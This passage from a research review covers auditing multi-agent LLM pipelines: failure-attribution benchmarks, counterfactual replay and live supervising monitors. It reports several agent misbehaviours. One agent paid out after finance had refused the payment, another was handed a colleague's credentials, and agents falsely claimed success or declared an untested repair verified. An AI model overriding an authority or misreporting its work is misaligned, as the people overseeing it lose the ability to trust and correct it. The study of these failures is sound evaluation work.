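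The free-text condition also lacked the investigation tools and the program that checked a report before submission, so the experiment shows the value of all three together, not of the format alone. A traceable citation proves only that the quoted words are in the record, so somebody still has to judge whether they support the claim.

### Repairing the workflow and running it again

The researchers next tested whether the diagnoses were good enough to guide repairs to the workflows. A second agent changed each workflow based on one finding, and a third reviewed the change. The repairing agent could not replace the model, rewrite the task or change the scoring. The researchers then ran each repaired workflow 20 times.

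| Workflow | Repair | Target failure in 20 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Check every payment against the customer's total for the quarter | 0 |
| Staff data | Send the employee's identity and permitted fields with each request | 0 |
| Contract review | Require evidence of a legal review of this contract before signing | 0 |
| Outage report | Check the evidence independently before recording a cause | 0 |
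| Discount | Check more strictly for unfinished approvals before sending the email | 3 |

In the three remaining failures, an outdated summary overwrote a real approval, or an early document presented an unapproved request as approved. The workflow still had no single authoritative record of the decision to check the email against.

Three failures in 100 runs is a good result, but it covers only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The true failure rate could also still be as high as about 16% after zero failures in 20 runs. The runs used for diagnosis don't provide a baseline because the researchers deliberately chose some with the failure and some without.

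The evidence that the repaired workflows still did their jobs is uneven. All 20 outage reports were complete and supported by evidence. In the staff-data workflow, an answer counted as useful if it contained at least one relevant keyword. In one run, the system rejected three requests to the specialist because they lacked permission details, and the assistant answered from the public directory that the budget allocation was pending. That protected the data but may not have helped the employee much. All 20 contracts in the retest were defective, and the workflow correctly escalated every one, so the test couldn't show whether it would still sign a sound one.

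New audits of the 100 repaired runs produced 30 findings about other problems. Ma and colleagues classified 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and 2 as unproven leads. In the compensation workflow, finance would reject a payment and another agent would then issue it under its own authority. The total stayed below $40, so a retest that checked only the cap would have passed.

### Traces from other systems

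The same auditing agent read 100 traces from MAST, a public collection of runs from seven agent frameworks that the researchers had not built. It reported one finding on each of 29 traces, and all 95 pieces of evidence matched the record. In one software task, an agent reported that it couldn't run a test yet and included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the repair verified. In another, an agent that needed access to one service received a colleague's passwords for nine services.

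Ma and colleagues did not compare these findings with the collection's labels or with an independent reading of the traces. The test therefore shows that the agent can work with unfamiliar logs and cite them accurately, but not how many problems it missed or how many it reported that weren't there. The logs were also less detailed than those from the built workflows. Every trace had at least one message with no named recipient, and 20 traces didn't include the text of the task.

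### Auditing medical teams of agents

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) audited, step by step, systems that imitate a meeting of doctors. In most of these systems, several agents, often in roles such as radiologist or surgeon, analyse a case, discuss it and settle on one answer. The researchers tested six systems on six sets of multiple-choice questions, three with text only and three with medical images. They used four models for each type of question and 100 questions for each combination of system, question set and model, for a total of 14,400 cases.

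The researchers had a model read 720 logs and suggest types of failure to look for, which two clinical experts reduced to ten. Two experts then labelled another 360 logs independently. They agreed well and found no further types. For the main audit, Gemini-3-Flash examined each run at fixed steps without interfering.

| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
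| An agent gives generic advice instead of its role's specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| The final decision relies on a speaker's role instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| The assigned specialties don't fit the question | 22.7% |
| The system contradicts its own earlier round without new information | 18.5% |
| An agent reports a fact or a visual detail that isn't in the source | 16.6% |
| Agents leave conflicting claims unresolved | 9.3% |
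| The decision ignores contradictions between the supporting arguments | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |
| An agent doesn't use the image or other input it needs | 4.6% |

Not every failure can occur in every system, so the shares have different denominators. They also depend on an automated auditor that was somewhat too strict. Clinicians reviewed 200 judgements in which it reported a failure and 200 in which it did not. By majority vote, they rejected 48 of the reported failures (24%) and found a failure in 6 of the other 200 judgements. The clinicians often disagreed about whether an answer showed specialist knowledge.

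An auditor can't use a failure that occurs in 98% of cases to separate bad runs from good ones. If the first reading is correct, repeating it only wastes time. The 98% figure matters because people might take the later agents' agreement as a second opinion, when those agents have rarely gone back to the evidence. Discussion also didn't reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5.2 alone answered 77% of one set of medical research questions correctly, while the six systems built on it scored between 67% and 72%. On a harder set of examination questions, GPT-5.2 alone scored 46% and the systems scored between 46% and 50%.

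Reliance on a speaker's role rose from 35% of summaries in the first round of discussion to 69% in the third. Discussion may make the problem worse, but the third round also covered more disputed cases, because several of the systems stop once the agents agree. It contained only 96 summaries, compared with 4,802 in the first, and the rate in those cases might have been high from the start.

### When a right answer rests on false consensus

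Zhu and colleagues use "false consensus" for agreement that doesn't come from independent checking. In one case, three specialist agents chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging lymph node disease. The agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Even if the option was right, at least one specialist had used a wrong rule, which could give a different answer for the next patient. An accuracy score would not reflect this error, and a doctor reading the summary would believe that three specialists had confirmed one another.

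Agents can even abandon a correct answer during the discussion because it was based on a false premise. One question asked whether an image showed a particular part of the skull. The first agent answered correctly but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents adopted its description of an operation in progress, and the group eventually agreed unanimously on the wrong answer. An auditor who checked only the first agent's answer would have missed its misreading of the image.

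The rates in the table combine cases with right and wrong final answers, so they don't show how many right answers rested on false consensus. An auditor can check a given run for false consensus by listing the evidence behind each agent's view and seeing whether any two agents got it independently. In the refund case, the summary described the item as damaged and the manager and the paying agent accepted this, but all three relied on the customer's statement.

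### What a built workflow can tell an auditor

Test environments are useful for studying what causes failures because researchers know the right answer, can change one condition at a time, and can repeat runs that would be too harmful to repeat in a real company. Their experiments show that agents can together break a shared rule even when each stays within its own limits, and that particular controls prevent this in the workflow tested.

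These experiments are much weaker evidence of how often deployed pipelines fail. All 240 contract reviews used the same contract, and all 480 outage reports covered the same outage, so more runs made the rates more precise for those cases but not more representative. The designers also chose which protections to leave out. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company of 11 agents. Each agent needs its own credentials for every system, and the server rejects calls from agents without them. An agent therefore can't open another department's records, however much it trusts another agent, although an agent with access could still tell it too much.

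Their environment also shows that restricting access doesn't solve the handoff problem. Its 300 tasks all involve at least two departments, and the scoring compares the agents' actions and the state of the databases with what the task required. Many models could carry out the steps within one role, but success fell markedly when a task passed through several departments. Some approval requests are deliberately missing information that a rule requires, so they test almost directly whether an agent would notice a gap like the missing photo.

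The medical study has similar limits. Its cases are multiple-choice questions with all the information supplied at the start, while a real patient's test results arrive over days and a doctor can order more tests. Systems that use tools or patient records may fail in ways that the ten categories don't cover.

A company can reduce some of these limits by building a test copy of its own pipeline, with its real policies, forms and permissions. The shop could take a few hundred past complaints, remove the photo from half of them, run them all through the copy and count the refunds paid without proof. If a model played the manager, the shop would still not know what the real manager does when busy.

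## Finding the faulty step in runs labelled by people

The designers of a test workflow choose which failure to look for, but an auditor reading the log of an unfamiliar failed run must work out which component went wrong and at which step. This task is called failure attribution. To study it, researchers have collected logs of agents working on benchmark tasks and had people label the faults. They then measure how often an LLM judge, a language model that reads the same log, names the same fault.

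### Four collections and their labels

MAST, the public collection from 2025 that Ma and colleagues' auditing agent also read, sorts failures by type. Six experts read runs on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Six of the types, and roughly a third of the failures, are misalignments between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another has told it. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model has since applied the types to more runs, bringing the collection to about 1,600.

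A MAST label applies to a whole run, so an auditor learns what kind of failure occurred but not at which step. The 14 types also come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that have no counterpart in MAST and arise when each agent keeps private records, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability.

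Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out to locate the fault. Their collection, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People designed one of these systems, Magentic-One, and a program assembled the others to suit individual questions. For each run, experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive step is then

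t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The faulty step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts judged this by reading the runs, without rerunning any of them.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert, and discussed each of these until they agreed. Then they checked one another's work. The whole process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run. The logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs, and Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the runs a developer could not reliably locate the fault from such a log. Some of the labels are therefore partly guesswork, and a judge that disagrees with one may be right.

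In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled every error in a trace rather than looking for a single cause. Their 148 traces, which include successful runs, contain 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace, and 575 of the 1,987 spans have at least one. Each label gives the error's type, span, evidence and severity. In one trace, an agent printed a tool's entire output although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters. The researchers had added limits like this one to the programming agent's instructions to bring out mistakes, so the error rate is not that of an ordinary agent. Four annotators labelled the traces, and their agreement was high on a separate set of 63 traces.

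In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches on 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including online retail, cloud-service incidents and web research. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent later corrected. Then they picked the critical failure, the earliest one from which the run never recovered. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, with an average kappa of 0.89. In three of the four groups of runs, about a third of the critical failures were misreadings of a tool's output, which occur at the handoff from tool to model.

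The difference in definition changes some labels. For one run in both collections, Who&When puts the fault at a step that Barke and colleagues consider harmless, because the orchestrating agent recovered by switching from a web-browsing agent to one that reads files. Barke and colleagues put the fault at a later step, where the system invented a file path.

Labelling by hand is slow, so newer datasets use models for much of it. In *ReCast* (2026), three LLM judges voted on the faulty step in each of 1,496 failed runs. At least two judges agreed in 1,112 runs, and people reviewed only the other 384. Three models can all miss the same kind of error, so a new judge's high score on such labels mainly shows that it agrees with older judges.

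### Three ways to give a judge the log

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the judge sees the log grow one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- By halves: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step remains.

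The table shows the results when the judge also knew the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent, generated systems | Correct agent, Magentic-One | Correct step, generated systems | Correct step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| By halves | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
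| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

A judge that reads the whole run at once can compare what the agents contributed, which helps it identify the one at fault. But it has trouble picking a single step out of a long text, and on the generated systems, whose runs have at most ten steps, it did worse than a random guess. A judge that reads step by step considers one decision at a time, but must judge each step before seeing its consequences. Repeatedly choosing the half of the run that contains the error is a compromise, but the judge can't recover from choosing the wrong half.

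Reading the whole log at once gets close to the faulty step more often than reading it step by step. On Magentic-One, it came within five steps of the labelled one in 43% of runs, compared with 34% for step by step. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods, first naming an agent from the whole log and then going through that agent's steps one at a time. This found 12.3% of the faulty steps on Magentic-One but used almost nine times as much text as a single reading. On runs of more than 90 steps, all three basic methods found almost none of the faulty steps.

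The earlier ranking of the methods did not replicate on Chen and colleagues' full traces. Reading the whole log at once was also best for finding the faulty step, at 28%, compared with 17% for reading step by step and 13% for searching by halves. They suggest this is because their runs have more steps, so a log presented in growing pieces eventually becomes too long for the judge.

### What later systems add

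The scores from 2025 are now mostly out of date, including the 11% that the best model of the time achieved on TRAIL for naming both the type and the location of an error. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model that reads each step together with the steps around it and the other actions of the same agent. On TracerTraj, a collection of automatically labelled runs, it found the right step in 63% of runs and the right agent in 81%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no special training, found the right step in 33% of the same runs, and the three Who&When methods did so in 18% to 22%.

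Barke and colleagues' system turns tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far into conditions that each step must meet. It then gives the judge a list of every violation, with the passage that proves it. In one retail run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, but the system counted the options in the tool's reply and found a different number. On the retail runs, the list raised GPT-5's accuracy in finding the faulty step from 30% to 43%. On Magentic-One, the list and a checklist of failure types together raised it only from 33% to 36%.

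A real violation can also lead the judge to the wrong step. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator made its plan as if a PDF had downloaded when it had not. The judge chose a safety block near the end of the run as the faulty step. The block was a real violation, but it came long after the decisive mistake.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this confusion between a cause and its later symptoms with a system called EMFA. EMFA starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back to the earlier steps that supplied the information used there. It then moves forward through those steps while a language model marks which ones introduce an error, pass it on, change it or correct it. EMFA also searches separately for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. The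 two searches produce at most four candidates, and a model judges whether repairing each one would have rescued the run.

In the refund case, EMFA should find that the summary introduced the gap, the manager's approval passed it on and the payment made it visible. On Who&When, it found the decisive step more often than the previous best systems, by 3.5 percentage points on Magentic-One and 4.4 on the generated systems. EMFA doesn't rerun anything, so its last stage still relies on a model's prediction of what would have happened.

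Agents that search the web are especially hard to audit because they seldom crash, and an early mistake can lead to a fluent, confident and wrong answer dozens of pages later. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed searches averaging 73 messages each. The critical error fell in the last third of the run in 46% of them, and the most common cause was poor handling of candidate answers.

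The auditor performs three audits of each run in parallel. The first is an open-ended reading of the run. The second takes each requirement in the question that the evidence doesn't support and traces it back to the point where the agent committed itself without checking. The third drafts a minimal plan from the question and follows the run forward until it departs from that plan. An adjudicator then reads the original messages around each proposed step and decides on the evidence, so it can side with one audit against the other two.

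With GPT-5.5, the auditor found the exact faulty step in 44.9% of runs, and chose a step within the range the annotator had marked as acceptable in 58.7%. The best alternative scored 39.0% and 51.9%. In 32.3% of runs, the auditor placed the step within that range, named the right cause and proposed an adequate repair. On another set of questions, Kimi K2.6 resumed its failed runs with the proposed repairs and reached the right answer in 17.4% of those runs.

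The labels behind these figures have weaknesses. Only one annotator labelled each run, so nobody can measure agreement between annotators, and a language model had already suggested to the annotator where to look. Liang and colleagues also kept only failures whose cause an annotator could justify from the log, but an auditor in a company can't discard failures with unclear causes.

### Predicting the label without comparing steps

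An agent might announce that a book is ready to be placed on a shelf after reporting in an earlier step that it never found the book. Each statement looks reasonable alone, so a judge has to compare the two to find the mistake. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) proposes four tests of whether high scores show that judges make such comparisons.

1. Input restriction: give a simple program only part of each run, such as one step at a time, and see whether it can still predict the label.
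2. Cue following: move or reword a telltale feature, leave the error where it is, and see whether the judge's answers change.
3. Residual accuracy: score the judge only on the runs that the simple program got wrong.
4. Aggregation: recalculate the ranking with a different mix of failures or a different scoring rule.

They applied the tests to three recent collections. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains runs in which researchers planted one error. In 311 runs of a text game, a program that weighs the words of each step without looking at any other step found the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. The same kind of program found 95% of the planted errors in 3,276 runs of another agent system.

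The game runs had a second giveaway. The method for planting errors left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both scored between 99.7% and 100%, which would have put them first on a leaderboard. When they added ordinary reasoning to the steps after the error, the smaller model's score fell by 98 to 99 percentage points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. General-purpose models that had not trained on the labels lost at most 9 points. The trained models had come to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

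A program that reads one turn at a time found 82 of the 163 errors in the second collection, AFTraj. GPT-4.1 also found 82, but this tie depends on the mix of failures.

| Type of failure | One-turn program | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (108 runs) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural (55 runs) | 20.0% | 54.5% |

They also differ in residual accuracy, since GPT-4.1 found 57% of the errors that the program missed. In the third collection, Aegis, the judge must name every faulty agent. Blaming all the agents in every run scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

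This objection is strongest against planted errors. Xu and Gao did not test Who&When, TRAIL or AgentRx, where the errors arose in the agents' own work, and their one-turn program did badly on natural failures. Human-labelled collections can still have patterns that let a judge score well without analysing the run, such as errors that cluster near the end, and always naming the last step can be hard to beat. The same tests should be run on Jiang and colleagues' 63% result, because their model learned from automatically generated labels. But the model improved LLM judges on runs from outside its training data, which suggests it learned more than the quirks of one collection.

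A company that wants to train its own judge could run the first test with little compute. If a word-counting program finds most of the faulty steps in the training data, the company should change the data before training.

### When a failure has several causes

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption behind most of these scores that each failure has one correct answer. They hired three experienced AI engineers to read 289 logs independently and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. An engineer who expects an agent to search the web first will fault a run for starting with code, while a colleague who accepts either approach will fault a later step.

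In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them, and score a judge on how closely its ranking matches. On this scale, where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on runs of generated systems, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that judges did badly in 2025 because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. That may be part of the reason, but they also used newer models and a scale that gives credit for more than one step, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed.

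One reply is that a clear rule removes much of the disagreement. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what a correct run looks like. Barke and colleagues' annotators used shared definitions and agreed closely. Chen and colleagues' annotators also worked from a fixed definition, but reached only moderate agreement before discussing their differences, with scores of 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the component on a scale similar to kappa. Another option is to keep one label but accept nearby answers, as Liang and colleagues do. This helps when the exact moment is unclear, but not when two causes are far apart.

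Following a rule makes labels repeatable, but a different rule would give different labels. Suppose we count the refund as a failed run because the shop paid without proof. Under Who&When's rule, the decisive step is probably the agent's first payment call, since asking for a photo at that point would have prevented everything that followed. Under Barke and colleagues' rule, it would be the summary instead, because the payment tool stopped that first call. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the manager would be at fault if checking the proof was her job.

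Each answer implies a different fix, and any of the three might have prevented the payment. A list of the contributing steps is therefore more useful to an auditor than a single decisive step. A study by In and colleagues found that judges from different model families give more varied answers than repeated runs of one model, and that their combined answers matched the experts' rankings better. To compile this list, an auditor should therefore ask models from several families.

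### Collections of failed runs

Who&When, AgentRx and most of the other collections contain only failed runs. Chen and colleagues recorded 380 runs but labelled only the 220 that failed. Testing on such a collection doesn't penalise a judge for finding a fault in every run, so the judge's score doesn't measure how often it would find fault with a sound run.

Failed runs alone also can't show which features of a handoff cause trouble. Suppose 80% of failed runs contain a note that doesn't name who must approve the next step. That suggests the missing name contributes to failure only if such notes are less common in successful runs. TRAIL includes successful runs, but its annotators marked only errors, so it has no labels for a tool that refused an improper request or an agent that passed on a condition intact.

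The selection also depends on how the researchers define failure. Who&When counts a run as failed when its final answer is wrong. By a similar test, the refund would count as a success, so nobody would have opened its log.

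## Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

On some sets of failed runs, a rule that always picks the last step as the point of failure matches the labels more often than a model that reads the whole log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested this rule on agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop in τ-bench, which scores a run by the final state of its database. On three sets of failed runs, the rule matched the labels 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse on all three.

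The rule scores well because of how the researchers defined the label. They knew the correct actions for each task, so after each of the agent's actions they could check whether taking the correct ones would still lead to the right final state. They labeled the first action after which it would not as the decisive step. If the agent had done nothing irreversible, they instead labeled the step where it gave up, meaning where it passed the customer to a human or last used a tool, which is almost always at the end of the run.

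In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%). The other 530 were omissions, in which the agent stopped with the task unfinished although it could still have completed it. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule based on position alone was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. (Random guessing does well here because the runs are short.)

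### Failures without a guilty step

The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step depends heavily on the task. For the same agent, it was 36% with airline customers and 2% with shop customers. For GPT-4.1 on telecom support, it was 87%. For a coding agent, it was 7.6% or 52.4%, depending on how the researchers tested whether a run could still be rescued. An auditor therefore can't assume that a failed run has a single decisive step, or that the share found in one pipeline applies to another.

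When an agent fails by omitting something, labeling a single step as the failure requires a convention, and a judge that follows a different convention will score poorly even if its diagnosis is reasonable. GPT-4o tended to pick an early step as the root cause, choosing one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 longer airline runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told a different judge that omissions were labeled at the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

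It is more useful to ask which required action is missing, where in the run a component could still have taken it, and which check should have caught the omission. In the refund case, the decisive step under Naagarajan and Streif's rule is the payment, because the shop could have asked for a photo at any time before it. If the agent had instead promised to look into the complaint and then closed the conversation, no step would be decisive, even though the customer would still be waiting.

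### Detecting silent failures

Omissions often go unnoticed because the agent reports no error and may even say the task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that such false claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures in some customer-service tasks, but only 3% in telecom support, where the customer also operates part of the system.

Naagarajan and Streif compared several methods of detecting failures on 660 runs, of which 64 had succeeded. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

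| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How far the model's internal activations differ from those in successful runs | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| How far the wording differs from that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| A language model's verdict on the transcript | 0.43 |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and companies that rent a model through an online service usually can't see them. Even the activation signal scored only 0.62 on the truly silent runs, in which no tool had returned an error. The judge model labeled 99% of all runs as failures. It was given only the transcript, but success depended on the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite handoff to a human as a failed one.

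Advani also found that judges did badly. No combination of the five models and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65. But simple detectors based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on customer service and 0.95 on another benchmark, much better than the wording signal in the table. One reason to be cautious about the higher figures is that wording depends on who is talking. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, the wording signal fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different model played the customer. A company that wants a text detector should test it on its own conversations.

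Alarms are also mostly false when failures are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor flags 10% of the good runs and catches 63% of the failures, as Naagarajan and Streif's combined monitor did. It raises about 127 alarms, of which 32 are real. If only 10 runs fail, about 6 of the 105 alarms are real. Such a monitor can help an auditor decide which runs to read first, but can't replace reading them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes eight weeks of incidents at one deployed agent system, where the best detector of silent failures was a person reading its output.

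### How counterfactual replay works

*DoVer* (2025) recommends treating the proposed cause of a failure as a hypothesis and testing it with counterfactual replay.

1. Choose a step in the failed run and write the action that the agent should have taken there.
2. Restore the databases, the files and the agent's conversation to their state just before that step.
3. Carry out the new action and show the agent its result.
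4. Let the same agent, with the same model and settings, continue on its own to the end.
5. Check the final state against what the task required.
6. Repeat the continuation several times, and do the same with the original action left in place.

An auditor can restore the state from a saved copy or rebuild it from the log. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a system that rebuilds it from the log. During the original run, SymTrace records every request to a model or tool, along with the reply. To replay the run, it restarts the agents and intercepts each request. If the request matches the record, SymTrace returns the recorded reply; otherwise, it stops the replay. From the chosen step onward, requests go to the live models and tools again. The method works only if the auditor has reset or isolated everything outside the agents, such as a website that the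 first run changed.

### Why a successful rerun proves little

If a developer changes something after a failure and the next run succeeds, the success may be luck. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings, and 39 failed at least once. They also tried to repair 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks.

| Repair | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
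|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.9% |
| Run it again after the system reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Run it again with advice from a critic model | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay and intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay and intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay and intervene at a step with visible symptoms, with an instruction to match | 1 | 20.1% |

Systems that received advice about the failed answer did slightly worse than those that just tried again. The targeted repair worked about three times as often with a third of the attempts, but the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of the instruction.

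Some reruns succeeded without repairing anything. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the system couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages. On a rerun it answered 30%, with a note that the figure was based on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer as correct.

### Checking that the replay is faithful

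A restored state can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved copies of 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They continued each run from the copy with a fixed sequence of actions and no model involved. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The copies didn't include the current position in the random number sequence used to determine when tools fail. Saving and restoring that position removed every difference.

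When the researchers made five copies of the same state, all five agreed with one another and some were still wrong. A tester therefore has to compare an unchanged replay with the original run before using replay to test a repair. Comparing only the final grades isn't enough, because the grade was the same in every case.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under the recorded settings, 42 reproduced the original outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the extra 26 had differed only in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login. If the printed text doesn't have to match, the counts are 66 without the reset and 70 with it, so the number of faithful replays depends on what the tester compares.

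Two reconstructions of a run can match on all three checks and still respond differently to a change. In one run, two reconstructions agreed on the outputs, the database and the test results. The agent had logged in repeatedly, and one reconstruction gave it the same access token each time, while the other gave it different ones. When the researchers added a logout, the first token stopped working in one reconstruction but still allowed changes in the other. A proposed repair that included a logout could therefore succeed or fail because of a detail that none of the checks covered.

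### Measuring a repair against a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name that uses replay to score models that diagnose failures. The benchmark's agents handle refunds, recalls and stock corrections in the simulated back office of an online shop. The environment always responds to the same action in the same way, and before each test the software repeats the recorded actions and checks that every reply matches the recorded one.

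The diagnosing model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action a′ at one step t. It can't send the agent any advice. The original agent then continues k times after the replacement, and k times after its own original action aₜ, which serves as a placebo. If Yⱼ is 1 when continuation j succeeds and 0 when it fails, the causal repair score is

ρ = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

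In one run, the agent owed a customer compensation for late deliveries. It paid the right refunds, but the email it sent at step 43 didn't contain everything required. Seven models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in 5 of 5 continuations. With the original email, it succeeded in 1 of 5. The score is therefore 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or +80 points. The 13 models tested gave these answers:

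| Replacement | Models | Success with replacement | Success with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a better email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

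The change at step 42 did harm, because the original refund had been correct and the agent often fixed the email on its own when restarted from there. Five continuations give only a rough score for a single diagnosis. If a replacement had no effect, a gap as wide as 5 to 1 would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and a gap of 3 to 0 about one time in six.

The placebo makes a large difference to the scores. When the researchers restarted failed runs from random steps with the agent's original action, 28% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, a diagnosing model would get credit for these recoveries.

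### What the models could repair

Canale and Soulis used 62 consistent failures, in which the agent had failed at least two of three separate attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five restarts. Grok 4.7 had the highest average, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a model. Anthropic's models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku scored 15.2 points higher at the highest setting.

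For five of the failures, no model produced a successful repair. Some runs contain several separate mistakes, and a single action can't correct them all. The 13 failures that broke three or more kinds of requirement had an average repair score of only +13.4. Twelve runs with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email were among the easiest to repair, at +73.5. An omission may not be traceable to a particular step, but it can be simple to repair if somebody notices it in time.

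Blaming the last step didn't work well in this test. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the final step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Models that agreed with the others about which step was faulty also weren't reliably better at repairing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth for repair.

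### Supervising a run as it happens

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent the same failures. A supervising model watched each run and had to approve every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. It could replace one action per run and didn't know whether the run would fail. The researchers mixed the 62 failures with 25 successful runs and deducted 5 points for every intervention.

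| Supervisor | Net score, all 87 runs | Repair on failing runs, live | Repair on the same runs, afterwards | Interventions in the 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | +47.1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | Not tested | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | +32.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | +37.1 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | +45.2 | 3 |

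Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but was the weakest live supervisor. It tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. The agent could still make the same mistake afterward. Four models were tested in both roles, and only Sol showed a statistically significant gap between the two. That is a good reason to test a supervisor on live decisions before relying on it, though it isn't evidence of a general rule.

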